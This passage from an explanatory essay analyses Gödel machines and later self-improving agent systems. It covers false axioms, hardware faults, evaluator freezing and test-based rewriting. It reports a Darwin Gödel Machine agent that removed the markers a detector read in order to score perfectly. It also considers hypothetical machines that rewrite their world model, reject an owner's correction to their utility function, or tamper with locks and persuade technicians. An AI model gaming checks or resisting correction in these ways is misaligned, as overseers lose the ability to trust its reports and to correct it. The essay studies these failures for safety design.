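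Even if check() refused any proof that contains both a statement and its negation, a technique could still get a contradictory proof accepted by using delete-theorem to remove one of the two lines before calling check(). Schmidhuber does guard against one source of contradictions: if memory changes while the machine is reading it, state2theorem adds nothing to the proof. That guard doesn't help here, because the machine read the input correctly and the axiom was wrong.

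His more general answer is to use probabilities. If A proves only that an event has a probability below 1, there need not be a contradiction when the event doesn't occur. The designers could replace "the input never reads 0110" with "the input reads 0110 with probability one in a million at each step". The machine could then record the input without being able to prove every target theorem.

But a probability can also be wrong. Under the new axiom, the chance that "0110" arrives in the 95 steps after installation is about one in ten thousand. This lowers the successor's expected total from 190 units by less than 0.02, so the rewrite still passes. If the true chance is one in fifty per step, the successor will earn only about 84 units on average. However often "0110" arrives, no observation formally contradicts the axiom, because a long run of unlikely events is still possible. This prevents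 the explosion, but it also removes the only sign in the logic that an axiom was false.

A better design would let the machine learn the rate. The axioms might give equal odds to rates of one in a million and one in fifty. A single "0110" would then shift the odds to 20,000 to 1 in favour of the higher rate. But the clause about destroying parcels takes effect at that same moment, so the machine learns this too late. It would also still have installed the clause, because the successor's expected total, about 137 units, is more than 120.

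Schmidhuber claims only that probabilities avoid "certain issues" of consistency. Probabilities don't help if an axiom assigns an event a probability of exactly 0 or 1, or if the arithmetic contains a contradiction. Designers can reduce the risk of false axioms by assuming less about the world, but weaker assumptions support fewer proofs and make the target theorems harder to prove.

### Errors in the hardware

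In the basic version of the Gödel machine, the hardware follows a fixed rule, F, which determines the next contents of memory from the present contents and the state of the environment. Real hardware sometimes fails to follow such a rule. Fallenstein and Soares prefer models that treat an agent as part of its environment, because such models fit the real world better. In these models, the hardware axioms are claims about a physical object and can be false like any other such claims. If a stray particle flips a bit in a register and the machine reads that register into a proof, the result can contradict F in the same way that "0110" contradicted the environment axiom.

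An error can also bypass the proofs. Most computers store text in a code in which ">" and "<" differ by a single bit. If the machine uses that code and this bit flips in the pattern that check() looks for, the machine will accept only rewrites it can prove harmful. Schmidhuber also describes setting switchbit to 1 as starting an unstoppable transfer of control to switchprog. If the builders implement that literally, one flipped bit can start a rewrite without any proof.

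Long proofs are also vulnerable to storage errors. Because check() tests only the last theorem, it doesn't detect changes to earlier ones in storage, and later steps will use the damaged version. If each pair in a proof as long as Milawa's (4.7 million pairs of data) had a one-in-a-billion chance of damage, the chance of at least one error would be about half a percent. With a one-in-a-million chance per pair, an error would be almost certain.

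Schmidhuber suggests that a probabilistic Gödel machine may be the most realistic kind. Its calculations of expected reward would account for faults in its own hardware, and its proof checker would have to allow for every theorem being uncertain. Such a machine could decide how careful to be. In the courier example, a damaged proof might lead to a rewrite that stops all deliveries and loses up to 120 units. If the chance of that is one in a hundred, the expected loss is up to 1.2 units. Running the proof technique twice and comparing the results might delay a good rewrite by one step, losing 1 unit, so the second run can be worthwhile by a small margin.

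The error rate in that calculation comes from the hardware axioms. If they give the rate for a new chip but the chip has aged, the machine will take too few precautions against errors. The calculation itself will also run on the aged chip. Small risks also add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing an undetected error, a machine that has rewritten itself 700 times has only about an even chance of having avoided them all.

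### Ten years spent on faster hardware

Schmidhuber sees no reason why a Gödel machine shouldn't improve its own hardware. He imagines one that will live for 100 years and proves that it should spend 10 of them building a faster computer from materials in its environment. If the machine gets no reward while it builds, it must get more in the remaining 90 years than it would have in 100 years on the old computer, so the new one has to raise its yearly reward by more than about 11 percent.

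Once the machine moves to the new computer, the old hardware axioms no longer describe it. An axiom about the old processor might specify how far a register advances at each step, and the new processor might advance it twice as far. If the machine keeps that axiom and uses the register's new readings in a proof, it can derive a contradiction, and from that any target theorem.

The machine therefore needs new hardware axioms. It has to derive them from its environment axioms, because the old hardware axioms describe a different processor. The environment axioms must cover how the new circuits behave and how likely the machine is to build them correctly. Later proofs then depend on the designers' axioms about physics and manufacturing, instead of on a description of one processor that the designers could test.

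If the new axioms take effect on a fixed date and the hardware work finishes a day late, they are false for that day. It would be safer for the axioms to refer to a signal from the hardware, with the old description applying while the signal reads 0 and the new one once it reads 1. The machine's proofs would then depend on the signal being correct.

Faster hardware can also change what u measures. Schmidhuber counts time in hardware cycles and doesn't require a cycle to last a fixed time. Under his reward axiom, which pays 3 units per cycle while two input bits read "11", one second of "11" earns 3,000 units on a processor that runs 1,000 cycles per second and 6,000 on one that runs 2,000. The machine could prove that the faster processor doubles its reward even if the courier never delivers another parcel, and the text of the utility function would not change.

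A change of hardware doesn't require a target theorem, because the machine would order and fit the parts through its ordinary outputs, which the problem solver can send without a proof. A technician could also replace a processor. In either case, unless someone also updates the hardware axioms, the machine will go on proving theorems from a false description of itself.

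## What later designs keep out of the machine's reach

A Gödel machine uses its utility function, its axioms and check() as an evaluator to decide whether to make a rewrite, and Schmidhuber allowed it to rewrite all three. Later designers have usually put part of the evaluator where the system can't write to it, sometimes to protect it and sometimes only because something has to stay fixed while the rest changes.

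### Steunebrink and Schmidhuber's implementation

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber described their attempt to build a Gödel machine in a short paper, *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, in the proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence* (eds. Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011). A longer chapter followed in *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (eds. Wang and Goertzel, 2012).

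Later designers found Schmidhuber's original utility function, u, awkward to program because it adds up rewards over future time steps, and a running program contains nothing that represents a future time step. But a program can contain a continuation, a data structure that holds the instructions still to run. A courier robot's continuation might be "read the next address, then drive there if the road is open and wait if it isn't". The machine can reason about both branches before checking whether the road is open.

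The utility of running continuation c from state s is then

$$u_{\bar s}(s, c) = E_{\mu_s, M_s}\Big[\, r_{\bar s}(s, env) + E_{\kappa_c, K_c}\big[\,u_{\bar s} \mid env\,\big]\Big]$$

M is the set of environments the machine considers possible, and μ gives their probabilities. K is the set of states and continuations that could come next, and κ gives their probabilities. The formula adds the reward of the present state to the expected utility of whatever follows, and the sum ends when there are no instructions left.

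The subscripts show where the machine looks each item up. The state that contains the evaluator is s̄, and the state under evaluation is s, which a switchprog may already have altered. Both u and r have the subscript s̄. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber call this crucial, because a machine that took u from s could rewrite its utility function in arbitrary ways. The old utility function still judges the new one, and the notation now makes that explicit. The new target theorem is

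$$u_{\bar s}(s, \{\text{wait\_until}(t);\ switchprog()\}) \;>\; u_{\bar s}(s, \{scheduler()\})$$

The scheduler alternates between the problem solver and the proof searcher, so the right-hand side is the value of carrying on as before.

The model of the world, M and μ, comes from s rather than s̄ because the machine's actions change the world, and later steps have to use the model the machine has updated to match. But the formula doesn't distinguish an update based on observation from one that a switchprog writes into memory.

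Suppose r counts parcels at the right doors, and continuing is worth at most 120 units, as in the 100-step example. A switchprog spends 5 steps overwriting M and μ with a model in which two parcels reach their doors at every step, whatever the robot does. The formula then takes its expectations over that model, so the left-hand side comes to 190 units, which exceeds the 120 for continuing, even though the real robot delivers nothing. The switchprog hasn't changed u or r. As written, the formula protects the reward function, but not the world model, from the successor. Designers could protect the model by also taking the rule for updating it from s̄, so that the old machine would accept only beliefs it could have reached itself.

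### What they built

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber wrote a programming language and a virtual machine to run it. The virtual machine stores a program's code, the values of its variables and its continuation in the same form, as linked pairs of data. The language has instructions that can build and change any pair, so a program can change all three while it runs. A utility function written in this language would also consist of pairs, so the virtual machine would give it no special protection.

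Beneath the pairs are some primitive functions that no program can inspect or change. Writing the interpreter in the language it interprets would let a program modify the interpreter too, but that interpreter would still have to run on something, ultimately a processor with a fixed instruction set. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber write in the chapter that "the regress in self-modifiability has to end somewhere," and they chose to end it early, with primitives that are few, small and fast. Their C++ version takes about 20 nanoseconds per primitive step on an ordinary PC from 2009, so a program has some 50 million opportunities per second to stop, inspect itself and make a change.

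In his interview with MIRI, Steunebrink calls the system Sleight. He says a process running on Sleight can easily cripple itself but can't crash the virtual machine. The unwritable layer thus guarantees that code will keep running, whatever the code is for. Sleight would still run a process that had replaced its utility axioms with nonsense.

The Gödel machine that was supposed to run on Sleight remained unfinished. In 2013 Steunebrink thought the problem of letting a program inspect itself at any moment was solved, but he was still working on writing Sleight's exact rules for running code into a program that Sleight itself runs. These rules are a Gödel machine's hardware axioms, and without them it can't prove much about a rewrite. He also wondered how well existing theorem provers would work, since they are normally built for data that doesn't change, and a Gödel machine's prover would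 have to reason about its own changing state.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber argue that adding a proof searcher to an existing problem solver is always harmless. Until the first rewrite, the searcher only uses a fixed share of processing time, such as half, and a computer twice as fast makes up for it. This argument doesn't cover what happens after a rewrite, and they caution that a machine with a badly chosen utility function will tend to turn itself into a poor program.

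### A second utility function to judge the first

Hein and Condat's *Can Machines Design?* proposes a Gödel machine that designs things such as software or spacecraft. Its problem solver produces designs by following rules, and its proof searcher can change those rules, the order of the design steps and the utility function u that scores the results. To make a change, the searcher must prove that the change scores higher on a separate "meta-utility function", u_meta.

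By default, u_meta is 1 if Schmidhuber's target theorem holds and 0 if it doesn't, so it adds nothing to the original rule. Designers can define it differently. Hein and Condat suggest that it could measure the originality of designs, if originality is likely to lead to a higher u later.

A separate utility function for evaluating changes to u could solve a problem that Schmidhuber's machine can't. The courier described earlier throws fragile parcels over fences and rejects its owner's correction to u. If it also had a u_meta that counted the parcels customers are happy with, the correction would score higher on u_meta than the current u, so the machine could adopt it.

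If u_meta itself contains a mistake, however, the machine will revise u to fit the mistake. In Hein and Condat's design, the searcher can also rewrite u_meta, using u_meta itself as the standard. This is Schmidhuber's rule applied to u_meta, which is now the goal that matters, with u as a proxy for it. Hein and Condat leave a proof-of-concept implementation to future work.

### An equivalence proof with read-only goals

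Zhang and colleagues come at the problem from Kleene's recursion theorem. They start with a function, f_T, that simulates any program x for at most T steps. (T here is a limit on the simulation, not the end of the machine's life.) An evaluation function V scores the result and a modification function M changes x accordingly. The recursion theorem then supplies a program ω for which

$$\varphi_\omega \simeq \varphi_{M \circ V \circ f_T(\omega)}$$

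The sign ≃ means that two programs give the same output for every input. Running ω therefore gives the same output as simulating ω's own code for a limited time, scoring it and running the modified version. The simulation needs a time limit because the theorem requires a function that always finishes, so V and M must always finish too.

Zhang and colleagues argue that if V and M are chosen to match Schmidhuber's decision procedure, such a program is equivalent to a Gödel machine and inherits the Global Optimality Theorem. This "rewrite-equivalence" concerns which rewrites the two designs carry out, not how they store their parts. In the construction, the axiom system A and the utility function u are read-only data. A Gödel machine can rewrite both, so the two designs can match only on rewrites that leave A and u unchanged.

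That exclusion matters in the courier example, where Schmidhuber's machine accepts the proxy that rewards short stops even when it has proved that its successor will start driving past the houses 66 steps later. A machine with a read-only u can't replace u with the proxy, but it can install a planner that uses time at doors as a guide. For a while, both machines deliver parcels at the same rate.

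The two machines respond differently to the rewrite that skips the stops. The successor of Schmidhuber's machine needs a theorem about time at doors, so it proves one and stops delivering. The other machine still needs a theorem about parcels, which it can't prove, so it goes on earning 2 units per step and finishes with 190. This assumes that the planner doesn't discover the trick through ordinary learning, which needs no proof. Two machines can therefore agree on the effect of one rewrite and still differ in which later rewrites they accept, because only one of them has changed its standard.

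Zhang and colleagues also prove a completeness theorem, which says that a finite series of modifications can turn any program of their standard form into any other source code. They count this as freedom to alter the mechanism of improvement itself. The theorem is consistent with the read-only goals because data that the program only reads isn't part of its source code. But the reachable programs include some that never read the utility function, so making u unwritable doesn't guarantee that the system will keep using it. The theorem doesn't show whether the system would ever choose such a program, which depends on V and M.

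### What designers gain and lose by freezing the evaluator

A Gödel machine's designers could freeze the utility axioms, the other axioms, check(), or any combination. Each choice prevents some failures but also rules out some improvements.

| What the designers freeze | A failure this blocks | A useful change this also blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Utility axioms | The courier accepts payment to pursue a marketer's goal | A simpler formula that always gives the same values |
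| Other axioms | The successor adopts a false axiom about delivery stops, which later contradicts what it observes | Deleting the axiom that rules out "0110" once that input has arrived |
| check() | The successor starts accepting rewrites that have only done well in a trial run | A checker like Milawa's later ones, which accepts much shorter proofs of the same theorems |

In the 100-step example, the simpler formula raised the courier's total from 120 units to 145, so locking the utility axioms means losing 25 units. The machine can recover part of such a loss without changing the axioms. For instance, it can keep a library of theorems in writable memory and have its planner use a simpler formula where it has proved that the two formulas agree. But it can't get check() to accept a proof about the simpler formula in place of a proof about u.

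Freezing the axioms is the riskiest of the three choices, because observations can contradict an axiom. Once the courier has read "0110" and recorded the fact in a proof, A proves every target theorem. A technician or a lucky rewrite might remove the bad axiom if A is writable, but if A is frozen, the contradiction stays for as long as the machine can read that input back from memory. Even with frozen utility axioms, the machine can then run a ruinous rewrite of its remaining software.

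Locking the text of the utility function doesn't necessarily preserve its role in the machine. Suppose the utility axioms sit in read-only memory but the scheduler doesn't. A switchprog could install a scheduler that never calls the proof searcher, and a problem solver that pursues some other goal. The axioms would then be intact but unused. As with the lever-pressing loop, such a rewrite may even have higher expected utility under the old u. To preserve the function's role, designers would have to freeze check(), the pattern it looks for, and whatever guarantees that no rewrite can happen without it. These make up a good deal of the machine, and they are the part Schmidhuber most wanted to see get faster.

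Something also has to enforce the freeze. A rule inside p is not permanent, because the machine can rewrite p. A virtual machine such as Sleight could refuse to write to certain pairs, although its builders designed it to allow such writes, and a separate chip could refuse them in hardware. None of these prevents the robot from tampering with the lock from outside, by persuading a technician to swap the chip or by swapping it with its own gripper.

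Designers who expect to make mistakes will want to be able to change the protected parts themselves. In the case of the thrown parcels, the owner could then correct u directly, without needing the machine's proof that the correction is useful. But a machine that could foresee that the correction would lower its utility, as measured by its present u, would have a reason to prevent it, and the better its planner, the more ways it would find. The owner's access is therefore most useful while the machine is too weak to interfere, or if u gives it no reason to.

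In the interview with MIRI, Steunebrink doubts that anyone will program an ultimate algorithm, start it and sit back. He expects that people will have to raise such systems somewhat as they raise children, with regular tests and corrections. That approach leaves part of the evaluation to people, whose judgment the machine can't rewrite directly, though it can still influence it.

### Systems that test their rewrites

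Several recent systems named after the Gödel machine rewrite their own code without proving that a rewrite is useful. They try the new version on tasks and keep it if its score, or an estimate based on scores, is good enough. They mostly rewrite the code around a large language model: the instructions it receives, the tools it can call and the order of the steps.

| System | What it rewrites | What scores a rewrite | Who can change the scorer |
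|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | A coding agent's own program, around a fixed language model | The share of benchmark tasks that the new agent solves | The developers |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) | The same | An estimate from the benchmark results of an agent's descendants | The developers |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) | Agents and the evaluators that score them | The evaluators of the current epoch | The system, between epochs |

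The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agents could rewrite their own programs, but not the benchmarks that tested them, the archive that stored them or the rule for choosing which agent to modify next. In each round, the system picked an agent from the archive, had it write a modified version of its own program, and tested the new agent on programming problems. New agents that still worked went into the archive, so a mediocre agent could become the ancestor of a good one. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the best agent's success rate rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

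They also describe an agent that raised its score by interfering with a check. The developers wanted agents to stop claiming that they had used a tool when they hadn't. A program searched the agents' records for such false claims, using markers that the agents' own code put there. One agent removed the markers and got a perfect score because the program detected no false claims. The agent changed what the detector read without changing the detector itself, much as a machine can leave its reward axioms alone and write "11" into the reward register. Keeping an evaluator out of a system's reach therefore requires preventing the system from changing the evaluator's inputs.

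A Gödel machine might not do better here. If its designers defined u as the detector's score, removing the markers would raise u, and the target theorem for that rewrite would be true. A proof would establish that the score goes up, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's test did.

Unlike a proof, a test score depends partly on luck. Suppose 80 modified agents all have a true success rate of 50 percent, and each takes a test of 60 tasks. The standard deviation of their scores is about 6.5 points, so the best of the 80 will probably score around 65 percent. A developer who keeps that agent will see a 15-point improvement that isn't real. With 500 tasks, the best would probably score about 55 percent. Longer tests reduce this error, but even a perfectly accurate score covers only the kinds of tasks in the test. If the axioms are true, the target theorem covers everything the machine will do for the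 rest of its life.

A Gödel machine's proof that a rewrite is useful also takes later rewrites into account, which an agent's own test score does not. The Huxley-Gödel Machine tries to account for them too. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the system estimates the long-term fitness of a clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants. This measure is called clade-metaproductivity. Suppose one agent solves 50 percent of the tasks but the versions it writes average 45 percent, while another solves 45 percent and its versions average 55 percent. A search guided by the agents' own scores would favour the first, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour the second. Its developers report better coding agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine produced, with less computing time.

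This estimate is the closest any of these systems comes to the left-hand side of Schmidhuber's inequality. But it is based on the descendants that exist so far, and a fixed benchmark scores them. If the benchmark rewards removing markers, a lineage that is good at removing them will score very well.

In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, by Iacob and colleagues, the evaluators change along with the agents, a method Zhang and colleagues call "controlled utility evolution". Dividing the run into epochs keeps the standard from changing constantly. A changing evaluator is attractive because a fixed test stops being informative when every agent passes it, and agents can learn its weaknesses.

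The drawback is that scores from different epochs don't measure the same thing. A courier that scores 80 under an evaluator that counts parcels and 60 under the next one, which counts only undamaged parcels, hasn't necessarily got worse. To find out, someone would have to run the old courier under the new evaluator or the new courier under the old one.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose an evaluator passes or fails each agent, and every new evaluator reverses a random 5 percent of its predecessor's verdicts. Each evaluator agrees with the one before on 95 percent of verdicts, but after ten changes, agreement with the original is only about 67 percent, compared with 50 percent for coin tosses. A Gödel machine's utility function can drift too, but the proof of the first change has to account for the later drift, at least in total. A system that only compares each evaluator with the one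 before doesn't have to account for later drift.

Systems that rely on their own judgement tend to stop improving, which Zhang and colleagues give as a reason to keep the scorer outside the system. They cite Self-Refine, a method in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers, which levels off after a few rounds. They also cite 2024 work by Huang and colleagues, who found that models often get worse when they revise their own reasoning without correct answers from outside. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has yet convincingly improved its own ability to improve. For now, developers would therefore need an outside scorer even if they had no worries about what the system might do to an inside one.
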